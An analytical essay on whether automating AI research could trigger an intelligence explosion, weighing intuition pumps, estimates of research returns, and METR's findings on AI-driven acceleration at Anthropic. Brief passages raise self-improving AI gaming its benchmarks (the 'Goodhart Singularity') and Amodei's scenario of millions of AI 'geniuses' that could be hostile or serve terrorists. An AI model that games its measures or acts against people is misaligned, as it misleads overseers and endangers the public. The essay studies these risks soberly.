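The same day, Alpöge announced that he and Anthropic's AI model Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, which concerns the distribution of prime numbers. The proof was 17 million lines of Lean. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* reports that independent mathematicians ran several checking programs on it within a day and found every step valid. People still have to check that the statement at the top of the file is really the Riemann hypothesis, because such programs can't. Hindustan Times initially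 found that nobody outside the team had reported doing so. Defector's *If AI Can Kill Math, Can It Kill Something More Important?* later reported that the proof had held up and that others had cut it to 300,000 lines.

### Patel's argument

Patel (2025) wrote in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* that if AI were close to learning as people do, training it on checkable outcomes would be "doomed". He had changed his mind by November 2026, largely because of mathematics. Patel (2026), in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, predicts that AI will match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, and possibly within months. He expects it to match the best experts in every field by 2030.

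He argues that wherever people could check an AI's answers and give it thousands of rounds of practice, AI went from worse than most people to better than the best within a few years. This happened in mathematics and programming contests. He says AI research has the same properties, because developers can measure whether a new method makes training more efficient or produces a more capable model.

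Patel even thinks AI research suits AI systems better than mathematics does. Mathematicians want to understand why a theorem is true, whereas an AI company will use a training method that nobody can explain. The New Indian Express' *An AI-yo moment for mathematics* quotes Terence Tao's complaint that "We've learned almost nothing mathematically" from the Riemann proof. An AI company could ignore the equivalent complaint if the new model was better. Toby Ord points out that there is very little evidence that AI can ask powerful questions or open new fields of mathematics. Patel accepts this, but replies that AI solved a Millennium Prize Problem without being able to do either.

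Patel expects much of the progress to come from persistence and from combining known ideas. His example is the transformer, the design behind modern language models. Many researchers had worked on attention, its central mechanism, before 2017, and the AI researcher Sholto Douglas thinks someone could have invented the transformer two years earlier. A recent proof concerning Yang–Mills theory, part of the mathematics of particle physics, gives this view some support. OpenAI's model built on methods that Tadeusz Balaban developed in the 1980s. The physicist Edward Witten said in Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy* that ten Balabans would have finished the work by the 1990s.

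The transformer is a weaker example than it looks, because it is easy only in hindsight to see which ideas would work well together. Researchers in 2015 could have combined many other ideas, and they would have had to test the combinations to find out which worked. Google's automated design search could not have found the transformer, which was outside its search space. A language model can search more widely, but it still has to select which experiments are worth the computing power.

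### Which parts of AI research can AI practise?

Much of AI research resembles the checkable part of mathematics. Transformer's *When AI starts writing itself* describes researchers adjusting training settings, running thousands of tests and looking for ways to get more out of the same hardware. If an AI rewrites code to run faster, a computer can measure the speed and confirm that the output is unchanged. The AI can then try again immediately.

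Other research is just as measurable but far more expensive to repeat. Suppose an AI needs 10,000 rounds of practice and an AI chip costs $2 an hour. The practice costs $20,000 if each round takes one chip for an hour, but $480 million if each round takes 1,000 chips for a day. Training a leading model takes about three months, so nobody can practise it thousands of times. Researchers rely on smaller experiments, but a method that works in a small model may fail in a large one.

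Defector suggests that a field is harder for AI the more it depends on experiments, and reports that an OpenAI researcher used 400 million tokens (the fragments of text that models read and write) without finding a realistic quantum theory of gravity. AI research therefore falls between mathematics and the natural sciences. It needs experiments, but they run on computers, so researchers don't have to wait for cells to grow or for a particle accelerator.

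Critics also doubt that researchers know what to measure. Cindy Wu objected on X that most of the work of building general AI is defining measures that a system can't game. Tom Reed, in a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, expects an isolated AI that improves itself against benchmarks to produce only a "Goodhart Singularity", in which scores rise sharply in the laboratory but mean little outside it. The name refers to Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being useful once people make it a target.

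Patel (2026), in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, answers that good measures already exist, such as how well a model predicts text it hasn't seen and how quickly it masters an unfamiliar video game. He adds that progress on a narrow measure has often carried over to other tasks. The transformer's inventors, for example, were trying to improve translation. He and a Princeton student also compared public datasets and model designs from 2019 to 2026, and found that better data explained more of the progress than better designs. The data had improved mainly through better filtering and better ways to generate artificial text, which AI researchers can work on without expertise in other fields.

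Testing AI on video games is a good answer to the claim that nothing general can be measured, but developers could still inflate the scores. They could train a model on thousands of similar games and raise its score without making it much better at learning anything else. In mathematics, the proof checker Lean rejects an invalid step however cleverly an AI disguises it.

The successes in mathematics also give an incomplete picture of how reliable AI is. In August 2026 OpenAI published ten proofs that it said had cost less than $2,000 each, but Willison (2026) noted that the company didn't say how many other problems it had spent that much on without success. A failed proof wastes only computing time, while a company that spent months training a model on a bad idea would lose much more. People still supplied some of the judgement, since Alpöge chose the approach to the Riemann hypothesis before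 Claude provided key steps.

### Better researchers and accelerating progress

The analogy tends to merge the claim that AI will become better than people at AI research with the claim that progress will then keep accelerating. Go and mathematics are evidence only for the first claim. AlphaGo Zero passed every human player and then improved more and more slowly. A proof of the Riemann hypothesis wouldn't make the next version of Claude better at proving theorems, except perhaps by adding a little training data.

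Patel bases the second claim partly on speed. Noahpinion quotes his estimate that an automated researcher, working ten times as fast as a person and around the clock, would do roughly 50 times as much work each week (42 times, if the person works 40 hours). In the research equation with λ at 0.6, 50 times as much labour makes progress about ten times as fast at first. Whether progress then accelerates depends on β, which measures how quickly ideas get harder to find, and we can't infer β for AI from success in Go and mathematics.

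In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, the technology writer Ramez Naam agrees that AI is already helping to improve itself, but estimates that the feedback loop would have to be five to ten times stronger to sustain itself, even if AI did all the research. He adds that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI and that he could be underestimating it too.

Published probabilities often combine the claims. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), Ege Erdil gives about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion will produce AI more competent than any human expert before 2029, and Daniel Kokotajlo gives more than 50%. Someone could give a low probability because they doubt either claim. Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040, which suggests that much of his doubt is about how soon AI can do all the work.

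Even after full automation, it might be hard to agree on whether progress was accelerating, because the answer can depend on the scale used to measure it. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* considers a process in which a quantity A grows at a rate of A × log A. A grows faster than any exponential, but log A grows exponentially. A company could therefore report a rising growth rate or a constant one for the same systems, depending on whether it measured A or log A.

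Even hyperbolic growth can look linear. In von Foerster's formula, world population rises to infinity in 2026, but land per person falls in almost a straight line to zero on the same date. Changing the scale changes the curve's shape but not the date of the singularity. Percentage scores on tests create a different problem because they have to flatten as they approach 100%, however quickly the models are still improving.

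The most useful scale for forecasting an intelligence explosion is A in the research equation, the amount of research labour that a unit of computing power yields. Doubling A means that the same chips do twice as much research, whereas Elo ratings and capability indexes don't measure research output directly. METR's finding that Anthropic's progress has doubled in speed relies on the company's own index, so a forecaster would need to know how a point on that index translates into research done.

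## Imagined companies with slower or faster researchers

No AI company has yet replaced all its researchers with faster and better ones, so there is no historical case to look up. Some writers invent one instead. Greenblatt and Lifland (2025), in *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation*, ask readers to imagine a company whose researchers are much slower than today's and to guess how far it would fall behind. Readers then apply the same guess in the other direction, to a company whose researchers are much faster. (An intuition pump is a story designed to bring out an intuition. Ryan Greenblatt wrote most of the post, and the guesses in it are his.)

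### Three companies

The table describes the three companies in the story. Its last two rows are calculated from the others. An H100 is an AI chip made by Nvidia.

| | SlowCorp | NormalCorp | AutomatedCorp |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researchers and engineers | 800 | 4,000 | 200,000 |
| Quality | median of a leading AI company | mixed, after rapid hiring | world's 100 best |
| Working time | 1 week | 1 year | 50 years |
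| H100 chips | 500 million | 10 million | 200,000 |
| Computing (H100-years) | 10 million | 10 million | 10 million |
| Researcher-years of work | about 15 | 4,000 | 10 million |
| Chips per researcher | 625,000 | 2,500 | 1 |

The working times stand for speed of thought. SlowCorp represents a company whose staff are 50 times slower than people, so they do a week's work in a year. AutomatedCorp represents one whose AI researchers are 50 times faster, so they do 50 years' work in a year. Companies with less working time have more chips, so all three do the same amount of computing. The 50-fold speedup includes a factor of three for working around the clock. Greenblatt assumes that running the AI researchers would take about a fifth of the company's computing power.

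He guesses that NormalCorp would need at most a tenth of its year, or about five weeks, to match everything SlowCorp achieves. This estimate covers only progress in algorithms, not gains from buying more chips. The step from NormalCorp to AutomatedCorp is at least as large as the step from SlowCorp to NormalCorp, so he expects AutomatedCorp to make progress at least ten times faster than NormalCorp. His best guess is about 20 times faster, which would fit a year of NormalCorp's progress into 18 days.

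The staff grows only fivefold in the first step but 50-fold in the second because each extra researcher working in parallel adds less than the last. Greenblatt and Lifland's numbers correspond to a λ, the term for this effect in the research equation, of 0.7 for the first step and 0.3 for the second, which makes both increases in staff worth about as much as a threefold increase in speed. Combined with the 50-fold difference in speed, this multiplies effective labour by roughly 155 in each step. Leaving quality aside, a tenfold speed-up in progress is slightly less than the square root of that increase, and a 20-fold speed-up is slightly more.

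Someone who thinks SlowCorp would be crippled, but that AutomatedCorp would be hardly any faster than NormalCorp, has to explain why extra labour stops helping at about the level companies have today. They would not need this explanation if they thought SlowCorp would do nearly as well as NormalCorp, because that view is consistent with expecting little from automation.

### Is today's mix of labour and computing special?

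A sensible company hires until another dollar spent on staff brings the same gain as another dollar spent on chips. NormalCorp would then be balanced between the two, and a large change in either direction would upset the balance. Greenblatt and Lifland compare this to growing wheat with land and water. A farmer would lose most of the harvest with a hundredth of the water, but would gain little with a hundred times as much.

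The formula for weak links shows how much this could matter. Suppose labour and computing are equally important at NormalCorp, and each step changes effective labour by a factor of 155. As before, σ measures how easily one input can replace the other.

| σ | SlowCorp is slower by a factor of | AutomatedCorp is faster by a factor of | Maximum speed-up with unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 | 12 | no limit |
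| 0.8 | 26 | 5.9 | 16 |
| 0.5 | 78 | 2.0 | 2 |

The two steps mirror each other only if σ is 1. If labour and computing are weak links, AutomatedCorp gains less the more SlowCorp suffers. So even if SlowCorp would certainly be crippled, that is not enough to justify expecting AutomatedCorp to be very fast. Greenblatt and Lifland try to close this serious gap in the argument by denying that NormalCorp is at a balanced point.

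They point out that the computing power used in AI research grew more than ten-million-fold in the 12 years after AlexNet, the 2012 image-recognition network that started the current boom. Progress continued throughout, so an input doesn't seem to stop helping once it leaves some narrow range. They add that companies can't hire researchers who think much faster, whatever they pay. This is a good point, because a company may stop hiring when extra people start getting in one another's way, even though faster people would still help a great deal.

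Their more general reply involves aliens who think 50 times more slowly than we do and whose AI researchers are only as good as our median ones, but who have as much computing power. These aliens could run the same thought experiment. Their normal company would be like our SlowCorp, and they would be unsure how much moving up to our level would help. If they argued that labour was about to stop mattering, they would be wrong by our own estimate of SlowCorp. The argument is no better when we make it, unless we have evidence about our own position.

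This argument works only against someone who assumes that today's mix is special without evidence about which input is scarcer. Greenblatt and Lifland accept that experiments varying the amount of labour could settle the question.

### Objections from the discussion

Readers raised several other problems in the comments on *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation*. One reader objected that SlowCorp, taken literally, couldn't train a leading model at all, because it has only a week and training takes months. Adding chips doesn't solve this, because chips have to exchange data, so ten times as many don't finish ten times sooner. He proposed a different SlowCorp, with 200,000 chips for 50 years but staff who work only four hours a year. He thought this company would achieve a lot more than the original, although it has the same labour and total computing.

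The post tells readers to ignore such effects, and Greenblatt suggested imagining that SlowCorp's chips are 50 times faster instead of 50 times more numerous. The commenter agreed in principle but couldn't set the intuition aside. If other readers can't either, they will underestimate SlowCorp and therefore overestimate AutomatedCorp's speed. A real AutomatedCorp would still have to wait for training runs, which Forethought lists as one of the two main obstacles to an explosion driven by software alone.

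Another commenter argued that today's methods are adapted to today's ratio of labour to computing. A researcher who suddenly had 625,000 chips would hardly know how to use them. Companies that had always had so few researchers and so many chips would have developed other methods, such as training runs that use far more chips at once and finish in a day, and software that does much of the routine testing people do now. Such a company would still be slower than ours, but by much less than a SlowCorp placed in our world.

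I find this the most damaging objection to the figure of ten. SlowCorp is slow partly because it lacks labour and partly because its methods don't suit it. Only the lack of labour is reversed at AutomatedCorp. If a factor of 2.5 out of the ten came from unsuitable methods, only a factor of four would carry over to AutomatedCorp. The commenter didn't offer a corrected figure, because he had no idea what research in the other world would look like.

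AutomatedCorp would also start with unsuitable methods, but Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) argues that the company could replace them quickly. Industries usually take years to reorganise around a new mix of inputs, but AI researchers who think very fast might do it in days or weeks. That seems plausible for software, but less so for any change that requires new data centres.

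Greenblatt cited the enormous growth in computing power as evidence that neither input is a hard limit. A commenter replied that the scarce input may be experiments nearly as large as the biggest training runs, and that such experiments haven't become more numerous, because the training runs have grown too. Small models may not be a substitute, since researchers probably couldn't have developed today's reasoning models by experimenting on GPT-2, a 2019 model that was too weak for the methods to have any effect.

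Greenblatt answered that AutomatedCorp could train a smaller model. With a training run a thousand times smaller, it could run many experiments close to that size. He estimated that this would set the company back by a little over four years' worth of algorithmic progress. It would make that up in two and a half months at 20 times today's speed, and in ten months even at five times. He also pointed out that if only the largest experiments counted, old discoveries made on small models would be useless now, but companies still use the transformer.

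Forethought adds that the world can run fewer such large experiments than it could ten years ago, because training runs have grown faster than the total supply of computing power. If these experiments were the bottleneck, algorithmic progress should have slowed. However, the number of researchers grew over the same period, which may have made up for the loss. Another commenter guessed that companies test new methods at no less than a hundredth of the final size, because what works on small models can fail on large ones. On balance, these replies weaken the objection but don't refute it.

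Commenters also doubted that AutomatedCorp could use so many researchers, since a thousand groups working in parallel might find the same 20 insights 50 times. Greenblatt replied that even with a harsh penalty for parallel work (a λ of 0.4), having 50 times as many workers would be equivalent to working about five times faster, on top of the 50-fold speed they already have. Speed may also have diminishing returns. One commenter described AI researchers as people with more time to think between experiments, and suspected that extra thinking soon stops improving the next experiment. Researchers learn which ideas are promising mostly from experimental results, and AutomatedCorp has no extra computing power to produce more of them.

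### Whose intuition?

The story is useful for finding out what two people disagree about. Suppose both expect full automation to make progress only three times faster. One thinks SlowCorp would do almost as well as NormalCorp, because researchers contribute little beyond starting the next experiment. The other thinks SlowCorp would do far worse, but that computing power would hold AutomatedCorp back. Because their reasons differ, different evidence should change their minds. The first should reconsider if better researchers turn out to get much more from the same chips, and the second if results from small experiments turn out to hold for large models.

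But the story's speed-up depends on what the reader assumes at the start, so a reader who starts with three will end with about three. Nobody has observed SlowCorp, and Greenblatt's figure of ten is a guess about one invented company that he then applies to another.

One improvement is to ask people who know the work. In interviews for Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025), five current or former employees of leading AI companies imagined that 30 digital copies replaced each employee, and that each copy thought 30 times faster than a person. This is 900 times as much labour, compared with 2,500 times at AutomatedCorp. The interviewees first estimated how much sooner the copies would have finished a project of their own that had lasted at least a month. Then they estimated the effect on AI progress as a whole.

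Their answers ranged from 2 to 20 times faster. Most said the main limit was how long experiments take to run, and one said his company already had a queue of experiments waiting for chips. They disagreed about how much designing better experiments could help. One thought people already choose experiments well and that noise in the results limits any improvement, while another thought a few experiments produce most of the value and that the copies would pick more of those.

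These guesses start from a real project, so they are better informed than a stranger's. But the interviews took place in March 2024, and the sample was tiny. Forethought found the interviewees through its own contacts and thinks they represent people who expect fairly fast progress. The scenario also assumed computing power would keep growing at its recent pace, whereas Greenblatt and Lifland hold it fixed. The range from 2 to 20 mostly confirms that experienced researchers disagree about the same things as the commenters.

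Forethought reports a survey in which eight AI researchers estimated how much faster progress would be if every employee were as good as the company's best one instead of its median one. Their median estimate was six times faster. If they are right, much of AutomatedCorp's advantage could come from having better researchers, not just more of them.

Greenblatt considers the speed-up at AutomatedCorp one of the biggest points of disagreement about an intelligence explosion. He thinks a software-driven explosion is likely if the speed-up exceeds about 15x. The story covers only the first jump, which could be a one-off, but he thinks a speed-up of more than 20x would still bring at least three years' worth of overall AI progress within a year.

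### A country of geniuses

In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, imagines a larger workforce. He describes an AI model that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields and works 10 to 100 times faster than a person. A company could run millions of copies, which he calls a "country of geniuses in a datacenter".

Amodei uses the image to ask what would hold such a country back. He thinks it would make a substantial difference but would not transform the world within days, because experiments and hardware take time. He thinks we should study the "marginal returns to intelligence", meaning how much being smarter helps with a given task. Other things may limit progress instead, such as missing data, the speed at which cells grow, laws on clinical trials, or systems too chaotic to predict.

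For biology, he estimates that the country would achieve 50 to 100 years of progress in 5 to 10 years. This tenfold speed-up is tiny compared with the increase in labour, and he doesn't derive it from the size of the country. He argues that about one major discovery a year drives more than half of progress in biology, and that cleverer scientists could have made many of these discoveries earlier. For example, biologists knew about CRISPR, part of the bacterial immune system, in the 1980s but took another 25 years to realise they could use it to edit genes. He is very sceptical that biology could make 100 years of progress in a single year, because some experiments have to wait for the results of others.

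Readers can check his reasons against the history of biology, which makes his estimate more useful than one based on the image alone. But hindsight is a problem here, as it was with the transformer.

In *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), Amodei uses the same country to ask what a national security adviser should worry about. He imagines 50 million geniuses appearing somewhere in the world in about 2027, able to take ten actions for every one that other countries take. The country might be hostile, or it might obey anyone, including terrorists or a dictator. It might also be peaceful but put much of the world out of work. Amodei thinks it could be "the single most serious national security threat" in a century (Fortune, 2026).

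This version is meant to show how serious the situation would be if such AI existed. It gives no reason to expect the AI by 2027. Amodei bases that expectation on the trend in AI capabilities. The word "country" also suggests a population with common interests and its own government. Copies of an AI model might behave like that, or they might be no more united than the customers using them. Amodei admits the analogy isn't perfect, since the geniuses' motives could be anything from obedient to alien.

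### A century in a decade

In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) imagine the real events of 1925 to 2025 happening ten times as fast, in the decade after 1925. In their scenario, the Second World War lasts about seven months. The United States starts the Manhattan Project in October 1926 and drops an atomic bomb on Hiroshima three months later, and astronauts land on the moon in mid-1929. The Cuban Missile Crisis lasts 31 hours, and President Kennedy has 20 minutes to decide how to answer the Soviet ultimatum.

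The exercise is about the strain on people and institutions, not how fast research can go. MacAskill and Moorhouse argue for the tenfold speed separately, based on their estimate that AI research effort is growing at least 25-fold a year, while human research effort is growing less than 5% a year.

If everything became ten times faster, including thought, the same events would just happen sooner. The danger comes from technology speeding up while people don't. MacAskill and Moorhouse therefore suggest a second version, in which the technological changes of 1925 to 2025 still take a hundred years, but people are awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day. This version is better because it doesn't also speed up the wars and negotiations that people have to carry out themselves.

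Real events give the exercise some evidence that the invented companies lack. Robert Kennedy, who took part in the Cuban missile crisis negotiations, later wrote that if he and his colleagues had been forced to decide within 24 hours, their decision would probably have been different and much riskier. MacAskill and Moorhouse also cite the approval of a Covid vaccine in the United States. A key meeting took place almost a month after the trial results, possibly because the regulator has to announce such meetings at least 15 days in advance. If technology moved ten times faster and the rule stayed the same, technology would change as much in those 15 days as it now does in five months.

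## How AI research compares with the cases

AI research resembles several of the historical cases but matches none of them on all four questions about feedback, bottlenecks, returns and loop time.

| Case | Did output feed back? | Next bottleneck | Returns | One trip around the loop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear pile | Yes | None until the rods went in | Constant | A twentieth of a second |
| World population, to the 1960s | Yes | Richer families had fewer children | Good enough for growth to accelerate | A human generation |
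| Cotton spinning | Only through profits and demand | Weaving and cleaned cotton | Unknown | Years, as mills replaced machines |
| Linear programming | Only through revenue | Stating the problem | r about 1.1 | A year or two between versions |
| Self-compiling compiler | Yes | Inventing new optimisations | Almost none after the second compilation | One compilation |
| Chip design | Partly | Human designers, then factories | r about 5 | A year or more |
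| Electrification | No | Rebuilding factories | One gain per factory | No loop |
| AlphaGo Zero | Yes | A fixed learning method | Diminishing | Well under a day |
| AI research in 2026 | Partly | Disputed: human judgement, experiments or chips | Disputed: r perhaps 0.5 to 2 | Minutes for code, months for a model, years for a chip factory |

Chip design is the closest match to AI research. In both fields, better products help people make the next ones, but people still do the decisive work and the loop includes slow physical steps. The main difference is that AI might take over the decisive work, which chip design software never did. The entries for AI are less certain than most of the others because much of the evidence is figures that companies report about themselves.

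### Estimates of the returns to research

A loop driven by software alone accelerates if r, the returns to research, is above 1. Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson collected estimates of r in Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). Most came from the research group Epoch AI, which compared how fast software efficiency grew in a field with how fast research effort grew. Nobody records effort directly, so Epoch used the number of researchers.

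In image recognition, for example, efficiency doubled about every nine months between 2012 and 2022. Epoch's central estimate of r was 1.4, which implies that cumulative research doubled roughly every 13 months. The table's last column shows what each r would mean if AI did all the research in that field.

| Field | r | Time for each doubling, compared with the one before |
|---|---|---|
| Computer chess | 0.8 | 19% longer |
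| Linear programming | 1.1 | 6% shorter |
| Image recognition | 1.4 | 18% shorter |
| Reinforcement learning (use of data) | 1.6 | 23% shorter |
| SAT solvers | 3.5 | 39% shorter |
| Algorithms in general | 4 | 41% shorter |
| AI chips, 2006–2022 | 5 | 43% shorter |

These estimates are rough. The estimate for image recognition ranges from 0.8 to 2.4, so even the most relevant field could be on either side of the threshold. The figure for algorithms in general comes from dividing a 28% annual gain in efficiency by 7% annual growth in American programming jobs and computer science degrees. Eth and Davidson advise treating this figure with particular caution.

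They then adjusted the estimates for AI. Improvements made after the main training run, such as fine-tuning, might raise r by up to a factor of two, and new capabilities that efficiency measures miss might double it again, so their best guess was 1 to 4. But all the data came from years when computing power was growing quickly, so for a loop with fixed hardware they halved the range to between 0.5 and 2. The threshold of 1 is the geometric midpoint of that range. The adjustments are judgements, not measurements, and any of them could move r across the threshold.

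Suppose the first doubling of efficiency after full automation takes a month. If r is 2, the top of the range, efficiency becomes infinite after about three and a half months. If r is 0.5, the bottom of the range, each doubling takes twice as long as the last, so the first four take 15 months and the fifth takes another 16. Progress can still be fast for a while when r is below 1. Eth and Davidson calculate that an r of 0.7 would make AI software about 30 times as capable in a little under a year.

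Naam is far more pessimistic. He thinks the loop would need to be five to ten times stronger to sustain itself. If by strength he means r, this implies an r between 0.1 and 0.2, well below the value for every field in the table. Even at 0.2, each doubling would take 16 times as long as the one before.

Naam also cites figures that OpenAI published about its own research. On tasks that would take a person less than 15 minutes, OpenAI's models succeeded without help 86% of the time. Benchmark scores suggested that one of these models should succeed at four-hour tasks 80% of the time, but in OpenAI's real research it achieved that rate only on tasks of about 15 minutes. Naam acknowledges that the tasks weren't the same. This is good evidence that people still do an essential part of the work, as they did in chip design. We can infer little from it about r, because an AI that needs frequent help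 today could still face good returns once it no longer needed that help.

The economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas also doubt that an explosion is likely. According to Noahpinion, they found that each unit of AI progress has cost more in research spending than the last, and they inferred from an economic model that ideas in AI research are probably getting harder to find. That makes an explosion less likely, but it doesn't mean r is below 1, since ideas also got harder to find in chip technology, where r was about 5. The rising cost also depends partly on how progress is measured. On a capability index where exponential progress looks like a straight line, each point can cost more than the last even if returns are excellent.

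The NanoGPT speedrun, a contest, could provide better data. Volunteers compete to train a language model as quickly as possible on standard hardware, so faster chips can't contribute to the gains. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* reports that people have spent about $2,500 for each 1% improvement in speed, including labour and the computing power for experiments. By tracking how this price changes, METR could measure how quickly ideas get harder to find, without counting researchers. However, the result would apply only to one kind of training, and methods that work in this contest might not work in the largest models.

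### Can labour replace experiments?

Eth and Davidson halved their estimate of r because past software progress may have depended on a growing supply of chips. The slow-corporation argument also depends on whether software progress needs more chips, since a company with millions of AI researchers but no extra chips would have to get more out of each experiment.

Counting computing power as well as staff can lower the estimate of r. Suppose software efficiency doubles every six months while a field's staff doubles every year and its computing power triples. Counting only staff gives an r of 2. But Ryan Greenblatt has suggested that research speed depends on labour to the power 0.55 and computing power to the power 0.45, and the METR researcher Thomas Kwa uses the same weights in his own analysis. With these weights, research input doubles about 1.26 times a year while efficiency doubles twice,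 so r is about 1.58.

Suppose AI does all the research and the number of chips stays fixed. If experiments need as much computing power as before, only the labour part of the input can grow, and r is 0.55 × 1.58, or about 0.87. If every doubling of software efficiency also halves the computing power an experiment needs, both parts grow and r is 1.58. The same historical data therefore imply a slowdown or an explosion, depending on whether better software reduces the computing power that useful experiments need.

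Eth and Davidson think research could often get more out of the same computing power. If researchers could train a model as good as GPT-3 on a laptop, anyone with a laptop could run experiments of that size. AI researchers could also find bugs before an experiment starts, stop it as soon as the answer is clear, and compare its results with everything else the company has learned. They might concentrate on methods that need little computing power, such as better prompts and better software around the model.

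Small experiments can sometimes replace large ones. For example, OpenAI predicted some of GPT-4's properties from models trained with less than a thousandth of its computing power. But predicting how a known method will perform at a larger scale is easier than finding out which new methods will work at that scale.

The main counterargument is that each increase in computer scale gave past researchers new problems to solve, and with them a new set of easy improvements. With a fixed number of chips, new easy improvements would stop appearing. Eth and Davidson accept that returns might then diminish much faster than in the historical data.

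They also consider how long it takes to train a model. If better methods made training 30 times as efficient, a company could cut a two-month training run to 20 days and use the remaining tenfold gain to make the model larger. Repeating this trade would shorten each trip around the loop, but every threefold cut would use up a threefold gain in efficiency that could have gone into a better model. Under Ord's theorem, a singularity requires the durations of all future trips to add up to a finite total, so a few shorter training runs wouldn't be enough.

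The cotton case supports the sceptics, because more yarn couldn't make up for a shortage of weavers. Early linear programming is more encouraging, because the simplex method found the cheapest diet without checking every combination of foods. AI research probably contains both bottlenecks like weaving and problems that a better method can shorten, but nobody has measured the proportions.

### A small loop that has closed

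AlphaEvolve, which runs on Google's Gemini models, is one real example of an AI system that helped make its successor cheaper. By Google's own figures, reported in 2025, AlphaEvolve made an important piece of Gemini's training code 23% faster and reduced total training time by 1%.

Amdahl's law explains why the second number is so much smaller. The figures imply that this code took up only about a twentieth of the training time, so making it infinitely fast would have saved only about 5%. A 1% saving is about a seventieth of a doubling in efficiency, so if AI software doubles in efficiency every six months, as Eth and Davidson estimate, ordinary progress brings a gain of this size in less than three days.

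AlphaEvolve's speedup of Gemini's training code most resembles the self-compiling compiler. Faster training code doesn't make Gemini better at finding improvements, so the gain wouldn't repeat by itself. But engineers can point AlphaEvolve at other code, as they did when it simplified a circuit for a Google chip, whereas recompiling the compiler again brings no further gain. People still chose the targets and supplied the tests, so AlphaEvolve automated only part of the research loop.

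### Has AI progress accelerated?

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (April 2026) tested for acceleration with four measures: Epoch's general capability index, a mathematics index, METR's "time horizon" and WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning problems. The time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes in half of its attempts.

For each measure, they fitted eight curves to the early data and checked how well each curve predicted later results, mainly those of the next six months. They then added another data point and repeated the test. This is stricter than choosing the curve that best fits the full data, because each curve has to predict results that weren't used to fit it.

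Three of the four measures had accelerated. Two straight lines described the trend best, one for older models and one for reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. The reasoning models started higher and improved two to three times as fast. WeirdML showed no acceleration, perhaps because it gives models only five attempts and no outside tools, conditions that AI companies haven't trained them for. WeirdML also had only about a year of data from before reasoning models, which makes a change harder to detect.

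Two straight lines on these scales suggest that progress moved to a faster but constant rate, meaning that k rose in the growth equation and p stayed the same. This is most like the 1998 burst of progress in linear programming solvers. But several curves that bend upwards continuously also did well on individual measures, so Epoch's test can't rule out the kind of acceleration seen in world population.

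The three measures that accelerated mostly cover programming and mathematics, where computers can check answers automatically, as they can in Go. AI may have improved more slowly at tasks without such checks. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) also points out that the best systems are becoming harder to test.

Epoch tested how fast models improved, but not whether AI was doing the research. METR studied both questions at Anthropic. A small METR team spent 11 weeks examining the company's test scores, computing power, staffing and employee surveys, and interviewed about 15 employees, according to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026).

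The team found that scores on Anthropic's own version of the Epoch index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* gives a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. The choice of method matters even more. Other ways of analysing the benchmarks gave anything from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from other companies reduced the estimate to 1.4. METR's overall range was 1.3 to 3, according to Rodriguez, in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*

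Several things other than AI assistance could have caused the acceleration. Earlier in the year, Todd had suggested in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that an unusually large increase in training compute might explain Anthropic's jump in capability. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. It thought that hiring, new data or a research breakthrough might have started the acceleration, but that none of these could explain why it had lasted. Its best guess was that AI assistance accounted for about 80% of the acceleration by October 2026.

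Outsiders can't check this figure properly because of Anthropic's redactions. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) adds that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. Chan and Huamani's *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* reports two more reasons for caution. The acceleration might be limited to well-specified tasks, and Anthropic might have understated its earlier progress.

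The finding fits weak recursion better than a self-sustaining loop. People still directed the work and Anthropic's computing power kept growing, so the finding doesn't meet Cunningham and colleagues' condition that outside inputs stay constant. The change at Anthropic also looks like a shift to a steeper straight line. With the arrival of reasoning models, that makes two increases in speed within about two years. They could be separate jumps, as in Hanson's reading of economic history, or early signs of a continuous acceleration. A single year of data after the second increase is too little to tell which.

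### Faster coding, faster researchers and faster progress

Estimates of how much AI speeds up research range from less than twofold to twelvefold, partly because they measure different things.

| What became faster or larger | Estimate | Date | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code merged per person per day | 8 times | Spring 2026 | Anthropic's own count |
| Output of a researcher | 2.5 times | Spring 2026 | Kwa's model, based on that count |
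| Overall pace of research | 1.7 times | Spring 2026 | Calculated from Kwa's estimate with Greenblatt's weights |
| Productivity with the best internal model | 12 times | October 2026 | Anthropic employees' own estimates |
| Growth of capability scores | 1.9 times | October 2026 | METR, using Anthropic's data |

Kwa started from Anthropic's claim that its staff merged eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024. If researchers used to spend half their time coding and AI helps with nothing else, eight times as much code makes them about 2.8 (√8) times as productive. The result barely changes if coding and other work are weak links, because AI must then have sped up coding by more than eight times, leaving researchers more time for other work.

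Kwa lowered the estimate to about 2.5 because AI probably helps most with the least important code. AI may also write more lines for the same job. If it writes 1.83 times as many, a figure based on limited evidence from an earlier experiment, the estimate would fall to about 2. Kwa notes that some of his colleagues at METR disagree with his assumptions.

Counting lines of code is like counting the spindles on a jenny, which gave far too high an estimate of its effect.

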